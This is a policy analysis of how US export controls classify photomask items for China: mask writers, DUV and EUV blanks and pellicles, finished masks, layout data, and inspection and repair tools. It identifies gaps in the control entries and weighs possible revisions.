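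The wide margin also makes the control hard to evade. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia designed AI chips for China that fell just below the American limits. If the placement limit for mask writers were 2 nanometres, a manufacturer could similarly sell a machine with an error of 2.5. It would gain nothing from selling a multi-beam writer with a placement error of 17 nanometres, because the masks would be useless for the chips that justify buying such a machine.

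The drawback of f.3 is that it treats very different machines alike. A used writer for 45-nanometre car chips needs the same kind of licence as the newest multi-beam machine. Officials have to judge what the buyer will do with the machine, which is difficult when a commercial mask shop serves many fabs. Refusing too many applications would hurt makers of ordinary chips and reduce suppliers' sales, while approving too many would let useful writers reach advanced fabs.

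A stricter limit would not remove that difficulty. IMS sells a multi-beam model, the MBMW-100 Flex, for masks from the 32-nanometre node down to 10. The American threshold for advanced logic chips falls within that range, so the same machine can make masks for chips on either side of the threshold. Governments could reserve their strictest licensing policy for the most accurate mask writers, but they would still need to know which chips the other machines were helping to make.

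The wide threshold therefore seems better than a narrow one, provided officials can tell mature uses from advanced ones when they review applications. The main machines it leaves out are less precise laser writers such as the SLX 3, which can make masks for the undemanding layers of an advanced chip but cannot replace electron-beam writers on the critical layers. Controlling these laser writers would probably achieve little as long as China has electron-beam writers, which can do the same work more slowly.

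## Mask blanks and pellicles

The entries for blanks and pellicles distinguish between EUV and DUV, unlike the entry for mask writers. An American supplier needs a licence to send an EUV blank or pellicle to China but usually doesn't need one for the DUV versions, although Chinese fabs print their most advanced chips with DUV masks.

### Making a DUV blank

Manufacturers coat the quartz plate of a DUV blank by sputtering. In a vacuum chamber, charged gas atoms strike a block of the coating material and knock off atoms, which settle on the plate.

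On an ordinary blank, the chromium film only has to be thick enough to block the light. The film on a phase-shift blank needs much closer control, because its thickness determines how far the light falls out of step:

phase shift = 360° × (n − 1) × thickness ÷ wavelength

Here n is the film's refractive index, a measure of how much it slows light. A film with an index of 2.4 must be 193 ÷ (2 × 1.4), or about 69, nanometres thick to shift 193-nanometre light by half a cycle, or 180°. If the film is 1 per cent (0.7 nanometres) too thick, it shifts the phase by almost 2° too much. The film must also let through the right share of the light, commonly about 6 per cent, so the manufacturer has to control its composition as well as its thickness across the whole plate.

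Manufacturers then inspect the blanks and sort them by the number and size of their defects. Mask makers use the cleanest ones for the most critical layers.

### Why EUV blanks are harder to make

Nearly all matter absorbs EUV light, so the lithography machine works in a vacuum and the mask heats up quickly, according to *euv masks*, a mask maker's product page. Ordinary quartz expands by about 0.5 parts per million per degree. A one-degree rise would stretch a pattern 104 millimetres wide by 52 nanometres, or 13 nanometres on the wafer. The glass in an EUV blank expands about a hundred times less.

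The blank also needs a conductive film of chromium nitride on the back so that the machine can hold the mask by electrostatic force. On the front, a thin layer of ruthenium protects the molybdenum-silicon reflector from oxidation, and a tantalum compound on top forms the absorber.

Reflection makes small flaws in the glass far more serious. If a bump 2 nanometres high carries through to the surface of the reflector, it changes the light's path by 4 nanometres, 2 on the way in and 2 on the way out. That is 30 per cent of an EUV wavelength. The same bump on a quartz DUV plate delays the light by about 1.1 nanometres, or 0.6 per cent of a 193-nanometre wavelength.

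In 2018 Applied Materials classed flaws in the glass as critical if they were more than 2 nanometres high or deep and more than 20 nanometres wide. The deposition process smoothed over shallower and narrower pits.

Flatness also matters more for EUV masks. EUV light strikes the mask at an angle of about 6°, so a part of the surface that is too high or too low prints slightly to one side. A height error of 50 nanometres moves the image on the wafer by 50 × tan 6° ÷ 4, or about 1.3 nanometres. AGC's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography (EUV) Mask Blanks* advertises flatness of about 50 nanometres on both sides of the plate.

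A manufacturer has to make each plate flat, smooth and clean, and polishing that improves one of these qualities can worsen another. Applied Materials expected that as deposition improved, the price of EUV blanks would come to depend mainly on the share of plates that were usable.

### What the American list covers

The table shows how the eCFR list treated the main items as of August 2026. The last column does not reflect the separate rules on end uses and end users.

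| Item | Entry | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV blanks | 3B001.j | Yes |
| Machines that deposit EUV reflectors | 3B001.k | Yes |
| EUV pellicles | 3B001.l | Yes |
| Equipment for making EUV pellicles | 3B001.m | Yes |
| Very sensitive electron-beam resists | 3C002.b | Yes |
| Coated DUV blanks larger than 125 × 125 mm | 3B991.b.2.b | No |
| Some general sputtering machines | 3B991.b.1.f | No |
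| Resists for light of 193 to 370 nm | 3C992 | No |
| Equipment for adding pellicles to masks | 3B991.b.2.d.3 | No |
| Uncoated quartz plates | None by name | No |
| DUV pellicles | None by name | Probably not |

The size limit excludes very few DUV blanks. Lasertec's *Mask Substrate* gives the typical plate size as 152 millimetres square, and even the older five-inch format is 127 millimetres wide. The entry sets no criteria for defects, phase shift or wavelength, so a cheap chromium blank and the best 193-nanometre phase-shift blank have the same classification.

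Paragraphs k, l and m apply to fewer countries than the older control on EUV blanks. A supplier may therefore need a licence to send an EUV blank to a country, but not to send the same country the machine for making the blank.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents American chip companies, asked the government to control similarly sensitive EUV items at the same level. Its comments grouped blanks with the items restricted only for Macau and embargoed countries, but this grouping does not match the list.

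### SEMI P37 and blanks that do not meet it

Entry 3B001.j covers blanks with a reflector of molybdenum and silicon if they are specially designed for EUV lithography and comply with SEMI Standard P37. SEMI is a trade association for suppliers to the chip industry. The standard, *Specification for Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Substrates and Blanks* (2013), sets the dimensions and tolerances that let a plate fit carriers, processing equipment and lithography machines. It also defines some film specifications and identifies properties that buyers and suppliers should agree on in their purchase orders.

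P37 is therefore partly a guide to writing a contract. If it leaves a property to the purchase order, a lower value for that property does not by itself make a blank non-compliant. This limits how far a supplier could escape control by selling poor-quality blanks.

Paragraph j requires blanks to comply with P37, so a blank with a non-standard width or thickness appears to fall outside it, however good its reflector is. Such a blank would probably fall under the AT-only entry for coated plates. A finished EUV mask made from it would also fall outside 3B001.q, which requires a blank covered by paragraph j.

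A buyer with a commercial EUV machine would gain little from this gap, because the plate would not fit. The gap could matter to a company building its own EUV machine, because it could choose another format. Chipmakers elsewhere have also discussed 6-by-12-inch EUV masks, which would need a new or revised standard.

The entry does not specify an edition of P37. SEMI published the standard in 2001 and revised it in 2009 and 2013. SEMI now classes it as inactive because it has not met the conditions for current status, but it is still valid for use. The catalogue entry from SEMI (2013) lists the related standards P38, for films, and P48, for alignment marks. Paragraph j cites neither, so a blank that fails those standards can still need a licence.

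A simpler entry could drop the reference to P37 and cover every full-size plate with an EUV reflector. The United States and its partners could make that change on their national lists without waiting for Wassenaar, as they did with pellicles.

### Coating machines, plates and resists

Paragraph k closes part of the gap by covering equipment designed to deposit a multilayer reflector for EUV masks. It applies to equipment that uses either ion beam deposition, in which a separate ion source fires at the coating material, or physical vapour deposition, a broader group of methods that includes ordinary sputtering. The paragraph does not mention P37 or specify the reflector's materials, so it also covers machines for making non-standard EUV blanks.

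It does not cover a machine that deposits only the absorber or the conductive film on the back. Such a machine might fall under the AT-only sputtering entry, but that entry requires a sealed chamber that can transfer wafers under vacuum. Equipment built solely for square mask plates may not meet that requirement. The same applies to sputtering machines for DUV blanks.

No entry in the equipment or materials sections of the electronics category names uncoated quartz plates or low-expansion glass. A supplier would probably classify an ordinary quartz plate as EAR99, the label for goods subject to American export rules but not on the control list. The classification of low-expansion plates is less certain, because the heading of 3B001 includes specially designed components, and a plate polished solely for EUV blanks might count as a component of the finished blank.

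A resist coating can change a blank's classification. Entry 3C002 covers electron-beam resists with a sensitivity of 0.01 microcoulombs per square millimetre or better, and substrates coated with them. A DUV blank with such a resist might therefore need a licence for export to China, even though the same blank without resist would not.

Few advanced blanks are likely to meet that test, because the most sensitive resists reproduce fine patterns poorly. At the limit, which equals 1 microcoulomb per square centimetre, a square 20 nanometres wide receives only about 25 electrons. That number varies randomly by about √25, or 5 electrons, which is 20 per cent. A resist that needs 100 times the dose receives about 2,500 electrons in the same area, and the variation falls to 2 per cent. Makers of advanced masks accept slower writing to get this consistency, and the slower resists fall outside the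 control.

### How EUV and DUV pellicles differ

A DUV pellicle is usually a film of fluorine-based polymer up to about a micrometre thick, held about 6 millimetres from the pattern. In the best DUV machines, light from each point on the mask spreads into a cone about 4 millimetres wide at the pellicle, so a dust particle 50 micrometres across blocks little more than a ten-thousandth of that light.

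Such a film would block EUV light, so manufacturers use membranes of silicon compounds or carbon nanotubes, some only about 50 nanometres thick. The membrane has to span about 11 centimetres without support. Scaled up to the thickness of a sheet of paper, a 50-nanometre membrane would be more than 200 metres wide.

In the machine's vacuum, no air can cool the membrane. The membrane also blocks some of the light, which passes through it twice. If it transmits 90 per cent on each pass, only 81 per cent gets through overall, and the machine takes longer to expose each wafer.

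The full text of entry 3B001.l is "EUV pellicles", with no minimum transmission or size. Paragraph m covers equipment for manufacturing them. Unlike paragraph k, it does not specify that the equipment must be designed for that purpose, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers general-purpose furnaces and coating tools.

Losing access to EUV pellicles would not necessarily stop production. Some chipmakers started EUV production without them and inspected their masks frequently for particles. But they risked ruining many chips before anyone noticed a particle.

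The list controls equipment for adding DUV pellicles and some tools for inspecting them, but only for anti-terrorism (AT) reasons. It does not name the pellicle. An official could argue that a DUV pellicle is a specially designed accessory for a controlled phase-shift mask, but this would probably fail if the same pellicle also fits masks in entries controlled only for AT reasons, because the American definition of "specially designed" excludes many parts shared with less strictly controlled goods.

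### Two blanks for one mask shop

Suppose a Chinese mask shop orders two blanks from an American supplier, both 152 millimetres square. One is a quartz phase-shift blank for 193-nanometre light, coated with an ordinary electron-beam resist. The other is a standard EUV blank.

The supplier checks the DUV blank first. It has no EUV reflector, so paragraph j does not apply. Paragraph h, which controls many phase-shift masks, does not apply either, because a plate with no pattern is not yet a mask. The resist is too slow to be controlled under 3C002. The blank therefore falls under 3B991.b.2.b, and the supplier needs no list-based licence to export it to China.

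The EUV blank meets the conditions in paragraph j. China has a mark in the relevant national security column, so the supplier needs a licence.

The supplier must still check the buyer and the intended use of both plates. If it knows the DUV blank is for an advanced-node fab, the end-use rules may require a licence. But if the mask shop serves many fabs and orders blanks for stock, the supplier may not know which chips the blank will be used to make.

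Once the DUV blank is in China, the shop can turn it into a phase-shift mask that an American company would need a licence to export there. The controls on phase-shift masks therefore do little to stop a Chinese shop from making them if it already has a suitable mask writer and can import blanks. The EUV blank has much less immediate use in China, because Chinese fabs have no commercial EUV machines.

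The outcome would be similar if the order went to a Japanese supplier. Japan lists EUV blanks but not DUV blanks. An American rule can also cover foreign-made equipment bound for certain Chinese chip companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security excludes DUV blanks from it.

### Whether to leave DUV supplies open

When the Bureau of Industry and Security added EUV pellicles and coating machines to its export controls in 2023, it said that nearly all the equipment in the rule was used only for advanced chips. That would not be true of DUV blanks and pellicles, because mask shops also use them to make masks for chips in cars, appliances and industrial equipment. In 2024 the bureau wrote that it had designed its chip controls to affect advanced production "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains".

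On a rough calculation, a control on all DUV blanks would fit that aim poorly. If Chinese companies produced 100 advanced designs a year, each design needed 80 masks, and mask makers spoiled one blank in ten, the designs would require about 8,900 blanks a year. The industry makes more than 600,000 chip masks a year, so the advanced designs would account for about 1.5 per cent of demand.

A narrower entry could control only phase-shift blanks for wavelengths below 245 nanometres, matching the control on finished masks. This would exempt the simplest blanks but still cover those for many mature chips, which also use 193-nanometre phase-shift masks. A control based on defect levels would more closely match what advanced fabs need, but it would be hard to enforce because buyers with good inspection tools could order cheaper grades and pick out the cleanest plates.

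Another reason for caution is that the leading makers of DUV blanks are Japanese and South Korean, so an American control on its own would affect few sales. The United States dropped controls on some plasma etching machines in 2015 because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement could supply them. That precedent fits blanks less well, since Japan and South Korea are members and could restrict their own suppliers.

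Critics of the open policy can point out that blanks are consumables. A fab can run an imported lithography machine for years, but every new chip design needs new masks, and multiple patterning raises the number. A coordinated cut-off of blanks could therefore affect new designs sooner than a ban on machines would. China is also trying to replace foreign suppliers regardless of export controls, so continued sales may only sustain its advanced production until domestic blanks are good enough.

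But the small number of blanks involved makes stockpiling easy. Resist deteriorates in storage, but a mask shop with coating equipment can strip it and apply a fresh layer. Controls would also give Chinese mask makers a stronger reason to buy domestic blanks, including for mature chips, and those sales would help local suppliers improve.

On balance, the case for controlling all DUV blanks is weak. A control limited to high-grade phase-shift blanks is more plausible, but only if Japan and South Korea join and officials can identify the fabs that will use the masks. Cutting off DUV pellicles would affect existing masks as well as new ones, because fabs need replacements as the membranes age. But pellicles are even harder to target than blanks, because the same 193-nanometre pellicle can protect a mask for an AI processor or for a car chip, and an exporter couldn't tell which from its specifications.

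## Finished masks and the data used to make them

A finished mask, unlike a blank or a pellicle, is made for one layer of one chip, so export controls can restrict it according to the chip it prints. Only one of the three main entries on the American list does this, and the other two depend mostly on how the mask is built.

### What each entry covers

Entry 3B001.g covers masks designed for chips listed in 3A001. These are mostly of military or space interest, such as radiation-hardened circuits, very fast converters between analogue and digital signals, and large programmable chips. The entry applies regardless of a mask's wavelength or precision, so it covers every mask in a listed chip's set, including the coarse ones.

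Entry 3B001.h covers multi-layer masks with a phase-shift layer if they are for lithography machines with a wavelength below 245 nanometres, which excludes masks for 248-nanometre machines. The age of the chip doesn't matter, so a 193-nanometre phase-shift mask for an old car chip needs the same licence as one for a new processor.

Paragraph h exempts phase-shift masks for memory chips that 3A001 does not list, so it does not cover most masks for DRAM and flash. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM used beside AI processors, is listed in 3A090.c rather than 3A001, so the exemption seems to extend to the DUV masks used to print it.

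The words "phase shift layer" leave another possible gap. *Phase Shift Masks*, a mask maker's product page, describes a type with no shifting film, made by etching trenches into the quartz at alternate openings. Quartz has a refractive index of about 1.56 at 193 nanometres, so trenches about 172 nanometres deep (193 ÷ (2 × 0.56)) put the light half a cycle out of step. An exporter could argue that a trench is not a layer and that h does not cover such a mask.

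The Bureau of Industry and Security added entry 3B001.q in September 2024. It covers EUV masks for any chip outside 3A001, including memory, if the mask's blank meets 3B001.j. A mask with its pellicle attached still counts as a mask.

Paragraph i covers templates for imprint lithography, but only those for 3A001 chips. It has no counterpart to paragraph h or q that covers other templates, so it doesn't cover those for flash memory, one of the main uses proposed for imprint lithography.

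Most remaining masks fall under paragraph 3B991.b.2.a, which is controlled only for anti-terrorism (AT) reasons. The paragraph exempts masks for "unembargoed" chips, a term the entry does not define, and simple masks with features of 2.5 micrometres or more. Whether a mask falls under this paragraph matters little for exports to China, because no list-based licence requirement applies either way.

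### Four masks for China

The table shows how an American mask shop would classify four hypothetical orders from China under the eCFR list as of August 2026, before checking the rules on end uses and end users.

| Mask | Entry | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---|---|
| 193 nm phase-shift mask for an ordinary processor | 3B001.h | Yes |
| 248 nm mask for the same processor | 3B991.b.2.a or unlisted | No |
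| 193 nm binary mask for an AI chip listed only in 3A090 | 3B991.b.2.a | No |
| EUV mask for a phone processor, on a standard blank | 3B001.q | Yes |

The first two masks may print different layers of the same chip. Fabs use 248-nanometre machines for layers with wider features. Adding a phase-shift film would not make the second mask controlled, because 248 nanometres is above the limit. If 3A001 listed the processor, both masks would fall under g.

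Exporting an EUV mask to China requires a licence whichever chip the mask prints. If 3A001 lists the chip, the mask falls under 3B001.g instead of 3B001.q, but it still needs a licence on national security grounds.

The third mask is binary. It only blocks light or lets it through, so it has no phase-shift layer and h does not apply. Binary masks are also used for newer chips, and since about the 32-nanometre generation chipmakers have used versions with a thin opaque film of molybdenum and silicon for critical 193-nanometre layers.

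### Why 3A090 does not bring a mask within 3B001.g

Entry 3A090, the main American entry for AI chips, sets thresholds for processing performance and for performance relative to chip area. As on the British list, paragraph g refers only to 3A001, so it does not cover masks for chips listed only in 3A090. Exporting the most powerful chips, listed in 3A090.a, requires a licence for every country, but an American company could send a binary DUV mask for one of them to China without a list-based licence.

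Some AI chips fall under both 3A001 and 3A090. Paragraph 3A001.z covers chips that match another part of 3A001 and also reach the 3A090 thresholds, as a large programmable chip might. Masks for those chips fall under 3B001.g. Masks for some large custom chips whose function the manufacturer does not know may also fall under 3B001.g, because another paragraph of 3A001 covers those chips.

The gap dates from the creation of 3A090 in 2022. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*, a technology distributor's copy of the list from 2022 or 2023, has the same wording for g as the current version. The Bureau of Industry and Security may have widened the gap by accident in 2024, when it deleted "neural network integrated circuits" from 3A001, reasoning that 3A090 now covered chips for machine learning. Any mask that had fallen under g because it printed a neural network chip then lost that classification.

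The omission looks more like an oversight than a policy, because the entries for software and know-how cover 3A090 chips. Adding "or 3A090" to paragraph g would extend the control to masks for those chips.

The change would be hard to apply because a mask maker sees the shapes on each layer, but not how fast the finished chip will calculate. Chip factories have the same problem with 3A090 itself. Under a presumption in the list, a factory that exports certain advanced logic chips must treat them as 3A090.a data-centre chips unless it has acceptable evidence to the contrary, such as a statement from an approved designer or, for a suitably packaged chip, a transistor count below 30 billion. Mask makers would probably need a similar rule.

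It would also close only a small gap in practice, because the end-use rules already cover many of these sales and a Chinese mask shop can make the same mask from an imported blank.

### A controlled mask from an uncontrolled blank

A 193-nanometre phase-shift blank can go to China without a list-based licence, but the finished mask cannot. Yet the blank already has both features specified in paragraph h, a phase-shift layer and suitability for that wavelength.

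Some difference in treatment is reasonable, since a finished mask saves the buyer the work of writing, etching, inspection and repair. A buyer without a good mask writer cannot use a blank instead. But h has no test for feature size, placement accuracy or defects, so it does not distinguish masks that only a few companies could make from those that many could. It restricts an easy 193-nanometre phase-shift mask but not a difficult binary one.

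A performance test would correct that. As it stands, h mainly affects Chinese buyers that rely on foreign mask makers.

### The worldwide rule for EUV masks

Paragraphs g and h exempt most American allies, but paragraph q applies worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security makes an exception for countries with equivalent controls and also allows limited use of standing exceptions for temporary exports, replacement parts, government use, and some technology and software.

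The requirement also covers software and know-how for making these masks, so it can affect hiring. American law treats the release of controlled know-how to a foreign employee inside the United States as an export to that person's country. For EUV masks, the bureau applies this rule only to people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in China or another country of concern. It exempts staff the company already employed when the rule took effect.

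The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in November 2024 that the rules controlled EUV masks for some of the most sensitive chips less strictly than those for ordinary ones. An EUV mask for one of the sensitive chips listed in entry 3A001 falls under g and can go to most allies without a licence. An EUV mask for an ordinary phone chip falls under q and needs a licence or an exception for the same countries. The association asked the bureau to apply the standard in g to both.

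It also argued that the worldwide rule brought little security benefit. Officials would presume approval for close partners anyway, so the applications mostly created work. An American-made mask would also remain under American law after it reached an ally, so the owner would still need permission to send it on to China.

The association acknowledged the bureau's reason for the rule, which was to encourage other governments to adopt the same control. As of August 2026, the bureau had not adopted the proposal, and the worldwide requirement for q was still on the list.

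The association is right about the inconsistency, but the inconsistency doesn't affect China, which needs a licence under either paragraph. The burden on allies shrinks as they adopt the control and qualify for the exception, as EU members could after the EU listed EUV masks in 2025. Once allies have adopted the control, the rule has largely served its purpose of encouraging them to do so, and the case for keeping it is weaker than it was in 2024.

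### From layout to mask data

A chip designer usually sends a manufacturer a file rather than a mask. Design software converts a description of the circuit into a layout, which records the shapes on every layer. The usual file format is GDSII, and a newer one is OASIS.

The layout must be corrected before it goes to the mask writer. At the smallest sizes the optics can print, corners come out rounded and the ends of lines shrink, so the fab distorts the shapes in advance to make them print correctly. Computational lithography software calculates these changes for a particular combination of lithography machine, resist and mask, so the corrected file may work poorly in another fab. A final program then divides the shapes into instructions for the writer.

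The list covers several points in this chain:

| Software, file or know-how | Entry | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout software for chips with gate-all-around transistors | 3D006 | Yes |
| Layout file for a chip in 3A001 or 3A090 | Probably 3E001 | Usually |
| Layout file for most other chips | AT-only or unlisted | No |
| Computational lithography for EUV masks | 3D003 | Yes |
| Computational lithography for DUV masks | 3D993.c | Under a separate rule |
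| Software and know-how for making masks in g, h or q | 3D001 and 3E001 | Yes |
| Software that rebuilds a layout from microscope images of a chip | 3D907 | Yes |

The American list does address DUV masks directly in its software controls. Paragraph 3D993.c covers programs "designed or modified" to develop or produce DUV mask patterns, which is broader than the "specially designed" test for EUV software in 3D003. Paragraph 3D993.b covers design software for multiple patterning. For their main control, both paragraphs use their own regional-stability rule instead of the ordinary country chart. The entry also refers exporters to the rules on end uses and end users.

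The status of the layout file is less clear. Entry 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing listed chips, and American rules count computer-aided design files as technology. But the technology must be "required" for the listed item, meaning peculiarly responsible for the features that put the item on the list. A complete layout for a 3A090 chip very likely meets that test, but a file for one coarse wiring layer might not.

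In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 3E905 for know-how used to make gate-all-around transistors. It explained that the entry covers work inside the fab, not a chip's GDSII layout file. A layout with such transistors therefore needs a licence only if another entry, such as 3E001, applies.

Fabs also give designers a process design kit, a software package containing the rules a layout must follow. Entry 3E001 excludes these kits unless they include libraries for items in 3A001. Neither the exclusion nor paragraph g mentions 3A090.

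### When only the data crosses the border

If a mask shop in China makes the mask, whether the shop is Chinese or foreign-owned, no finished mask crosses the border, and paragraphs g, h and q have no export to restrict. The control on the data then matters instead, and it can be stricter or looser than the control on the mask.

An American company might want a Chinese fab to make an ordinary 28-nanometre network processor that falls outside both 3A001 and 3A090. If it buys a 193-nanometre phase-shift mask from an American shop and ships it to the fab, it needs a licence under paragraph h. If it sends the layout to a mask shop near the fab, it probably doesn't need one. Paragraph 3B991.b.2.a mentions mask "designs", but its controls apply only for anti-terrorism reasons. An official could classify the layout file as technology for making a mask covered by paragraph h, but the features that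 bring a mask under that paragraph come from the film and the wavelength, and the same pattern could go on a binary mask.

For an AI chip listed only in 3A090, the layout file probably needs a licence under 3E001, but a binary DUV mask carrying part of the same design does not need one under the mask entries. An exporter could not safely rely on this difference, because someone with the right microscope can read the pattern on a mask. American rules treat the inspection of an object as a release of technology if it reveals controlled information.

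Neither result affects a chip that a Chinese company designs and manufactures in China with masks made there, because the layout does not enter the country from abroad. Entry 3E001 does require a licence to send know-how for a 3A090 chip from China to any other country, if the know-how is subject to American law. That can stop a Chinese designer from using a foreign fab, but not from sending its file to a mask shop in China.

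For those chips, the American list can affect mask production only through what the mask shop and the fab import, such as mask writers and pattern software. Separate rules limit the help that Americans may give. Paragraph h may even encourage local production, since a Chinese fab needs no licence for phase-shift masks it buys in China.

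## Mask inspection, measurement and repair tools

A Chinese mask shop that imports blanks and draws its own patterns still has to find and fix the defects in its masks. The US control list restricts inspection tools designed for EUV masks, but companies can export most tools for checking and repairing DUV masks to China without a list-based licence.

### How one flaw ruins many chips

A flaw on a mask prints at every exposure, whereas a speck of dust on a wafer usually spoils only one chip. A lithography machine exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, and a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 such fields. If eight phone chips fit in a field, a fatal flaw in one of the eight copies on the mask ruins one chip in eight. A large AI processor can fill the whole field, in which case the flaw ruins every chip on every wafer until the fab finds it.

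Close to the optical limit, errors on the mask do not shrink by the full factor of four. Engineers estimate the result as

error on the wafer = enhancement factor × error on the mask ÷ 4

The factor is about 1 for coarse patterns but can reach 3 or more for the finest lines. At a factor of 3, a line that is 8 nanometres too wide on the mask may print 6 nanometres too wide instead of 2.

Multiple patterning adds masks, any of which can be defective. If inspectors miss a fatal flaw on 1 per cent of masks, a set of 60 has a 55 per cent chance of containing no such flaw, and a set of 80 has a 45 per cent chance.

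### Finding defects

Most inspection tools scan the mask with ultraviolet light and compare the image with a reference. In die-to-die inspection, the reference is another copy of the same chip on the same mask, and any difference suggests a defect. This method misses errors that appear in both copies, and it cannot be used for a processor so large that the mask holds only one copy.

Die-to-database inspection uses the design file as the reference. Software calculates how a perfect mask would look through the tool's optics, including the rounding of corners, and compares that with the real image. The calculation has to be very accurate. With pixels 55 nanometres wide, the pattern area of a full-size mask contains about 4.5 trillion of them, so even one false alarm per billion pixels would give an engineer about 4,500 spots to review.

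Ultraviolet light can miss bumps buried in an EUV mask, as it can in a blank, so some tools use EUV light instead. Lasertec introduced the first commercial tool of this kind for patterned masks in 2019. It can also inspect a mask through its pellicle, which ultraviolet tools cannot do with some EUV pellicles.

Electron beams resolve finer detail than ultraviolet light but are slow. A single beam recording 100 million pixels a second, each 10 nanometres wide, would take 16 days to cover the mask. Mask shops therefore use electron beams on selected areas, or tools with many beams. Electron beams also cannot show whether a phase-shifting film has the right effect on light.

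### Measuring where the pattern lies

A mask without defects can still have its pattern slightly out of place. Placement metrology tools move the mask on a laser-tracked stage and measure how far many of its features are from their designed positions. Small temperature changes can spoil the measurement. Warming a quartz plate by a hundredth of a degree stretches the pattern by about half a nanometre, which is a large error when double patterning allows less than 3 nanometres of placement error.

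These measurements also help the shop improve its next mask. If a mask writer consistently puts features in one corner 5 nanometres too far to the left, engineers can program it to shift them back to the right. This doesn't remove random errors, but an older writer with good metrology can produce better masks than it could without correction.

### Repairing masks

An ion-beam repair tool removes unwanted absorber with a focused beam, usually of gallium. It can also fill a gap by using the beam to break down a gas, which leaves an opaque deposit where the beam hits. But gallium lodges in the quartz and makes it less transparent, and the beam can erode the plate.

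Electron-beam repair tools don't use gallium. They release a gas near the defect, and the electrons trigger a reaction that etches or deposits material only where they strike. The operator still has to stop at the right depth, because cutting 5 nanometres too far into the quartz shifts the phase of 193-nanometre light by about 5°. Other tools scrape off excess material with a very fine tip or vaporise it with a laser.

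Without repair, a shop would have to throw away most of its complex masks. If masks have two serious defects on average, scattered at random, only e⁻², or about 14 per cent, have none. The shop would have to write about seven masks to get one good one. It could easily import the extra blanks, but writing them would tie up its mask writers, which are much harder to replace.

### The control on EUV inspection tools

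Paragraph 3B002.c covers "inspection equipment designed for" EUV mask blanks or patterned EUV masks. It dates from October 2023, when *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Federal Register, 2023) abolished a separate entry for advanced chip equipment and moved its items, along with new ones, to 3B001 and 3B002. *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* (Tom's Hardware) names Lasertec among the ten companies whose products were on Japan's matching list.

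The control on the related software covers more countries than the control on the machine. Entry 3D002 applies to software specially designed for using anything in 3B002, and its column in the country chart includes nearly every country. An American ally can therefore receive the machine without a licence, but the software for it needs a licence or an exception.

The heading of 3B002 refers to equipment for testing or inspecting semiconductor devices, and a mask is not a semiconductor device. Officials are unlikely to accept the argument that the heading therefore excludes mask inspection tools, because this literal reading would leave paragraph c with nothing to control.

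The phrase "designed for" is a more serious difficulty. EUV and DUV masks have the same outer dimensions, so a tool built for one may physically accept the other. Elsewhere the eCFR list uses "capable of" to cover anything a machine can do. "Designed for" suggests a narrower test, based on what the manufacturer developed the tool to inspect. Paragraph c would probably not cover an electron-beam tool developed for DUV masks, even if a buyer managed to inspect an EUV mask with it.

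A tool developed for both EUV and DUV masks probably falls under the EUV control, since the paragraph does not say "designed only for". The control may therefore unintentionally restrict some of the best DUV inspection tools. KLA, for example, has sold its Teron 640 line, which uses 193-nanometre light, for both kinds of mask. A manufacturer could try to avoid the control by developing a version that lacks the hardware and software for reflective masks but inspects DUV masks just as well.

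Paragraph c may also miss some EUV tools. It mentions inspection but not metrology, while the newer entry for wafer tools, 3B993.q, mentions both. An exporter could argue that a machine that only measures the placement of features on EUV masks does not inspect them.

### The entries for other mask tools

The table shows the likely treatment under the August 2026 list, before the exporter checks the end-use and end-user rules.

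| Tool | Entry | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection with EUV light | 3B002.c | Yes |
| Inspection designed for both EUV and DUV masks | Probably 3B002.c | Probably |
| Inspection designed only for DUV masks | 3B991.b.2.e | No |
| Placement metrology for DUV masks | Probably 3B991.b.2.e | No |
| Electron-beam, laser or mechanical repair | 3B991.b.2.d.3 | Probably not |
| Multifunctional ion-beam repair | 3B992.b.6 | Probably not |

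Paragraph 3B991.b.2.e covers computer-controlled mask and pellicle inspection tools with a resolution of 0.25 micrometres or finer and a precision of 0.75 micrometres or finer over at least 63.5 millimetres. Any tool good enough for modern masks easily meets both limits, so the entry does not distinguish the best DUV-only inspection tool from a 1990s tool.

Paragraph b.2.d.3 covers equipment for "altering masks or reticles or adding pellicles to remove defects" and sets no performance threshold. The ion-beam paragraph, 3B992.b.6, covers only equipment with either position feedback precise to 1 micrometre or a signal converter with an accuracy above 12 bits, which a modern repair tool would normally have.

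It is unclear whether 3B001.f.3, the entry for mask writers, also covers repair tools that use electron, ion or laser beams. An electron-beam repair tool has a deflected, focused beam far narrower than 65 nanometres and can position a repair within a few nanometres. If repair counts as "mask making", the tool might meet the spot-and-placement test and need a licence. The AT-only repair paragraph in 3B991 does not rule this out, because 3B991 covers only equipment that 3B001 does not control.

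The f.3 control probably does not apply to repair tools, because its placement test concerns an image written across the plate, while a repair tool lines up its work with the features next to the defect. The EU list contains the same test, so German officials could have to decide whether it covers a repair tool that Carl Zeiss exports.

Electron microscopes for copying chip designs come under a much stricter US entry, 3B903, which applies worldwide. This entry would rarely cover a mask inspection tool, because it covers only microscopes that are designed to image chips and have an accelerating voltage above 21 kilovolts. Mask inspection normally uses much lower voltages. The EU added microscopes for copying chip designs to its own list in 2025, according to Mondaq.

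### The newer controls cover wafers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) introduced entry 3B993, and exporters had to comply with it from 31 December 2024. Its inspection paragraph, q.1, covers tools that can detect defects of 21 nanometres or less on patterned wafers, accept wafers at least 300 millimetres across, and have one of four listed features, such as a light source below 400 nanometres or more than one electron beam. Mask inspection tools handle square plates 152 millimetres wide and fall outside the paragraph, regardless of their sensitivity.

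Paragraph q.2 covers machines that measure the shape of wafers before exposure, or the focus and alignment of patterns already printed on them. A related entry, 3B994, covers tools that measure thin films and transistor dimensions on wafers. As of August 2026, neither entry mentioned masks in its inspection and metrology paragraphs.

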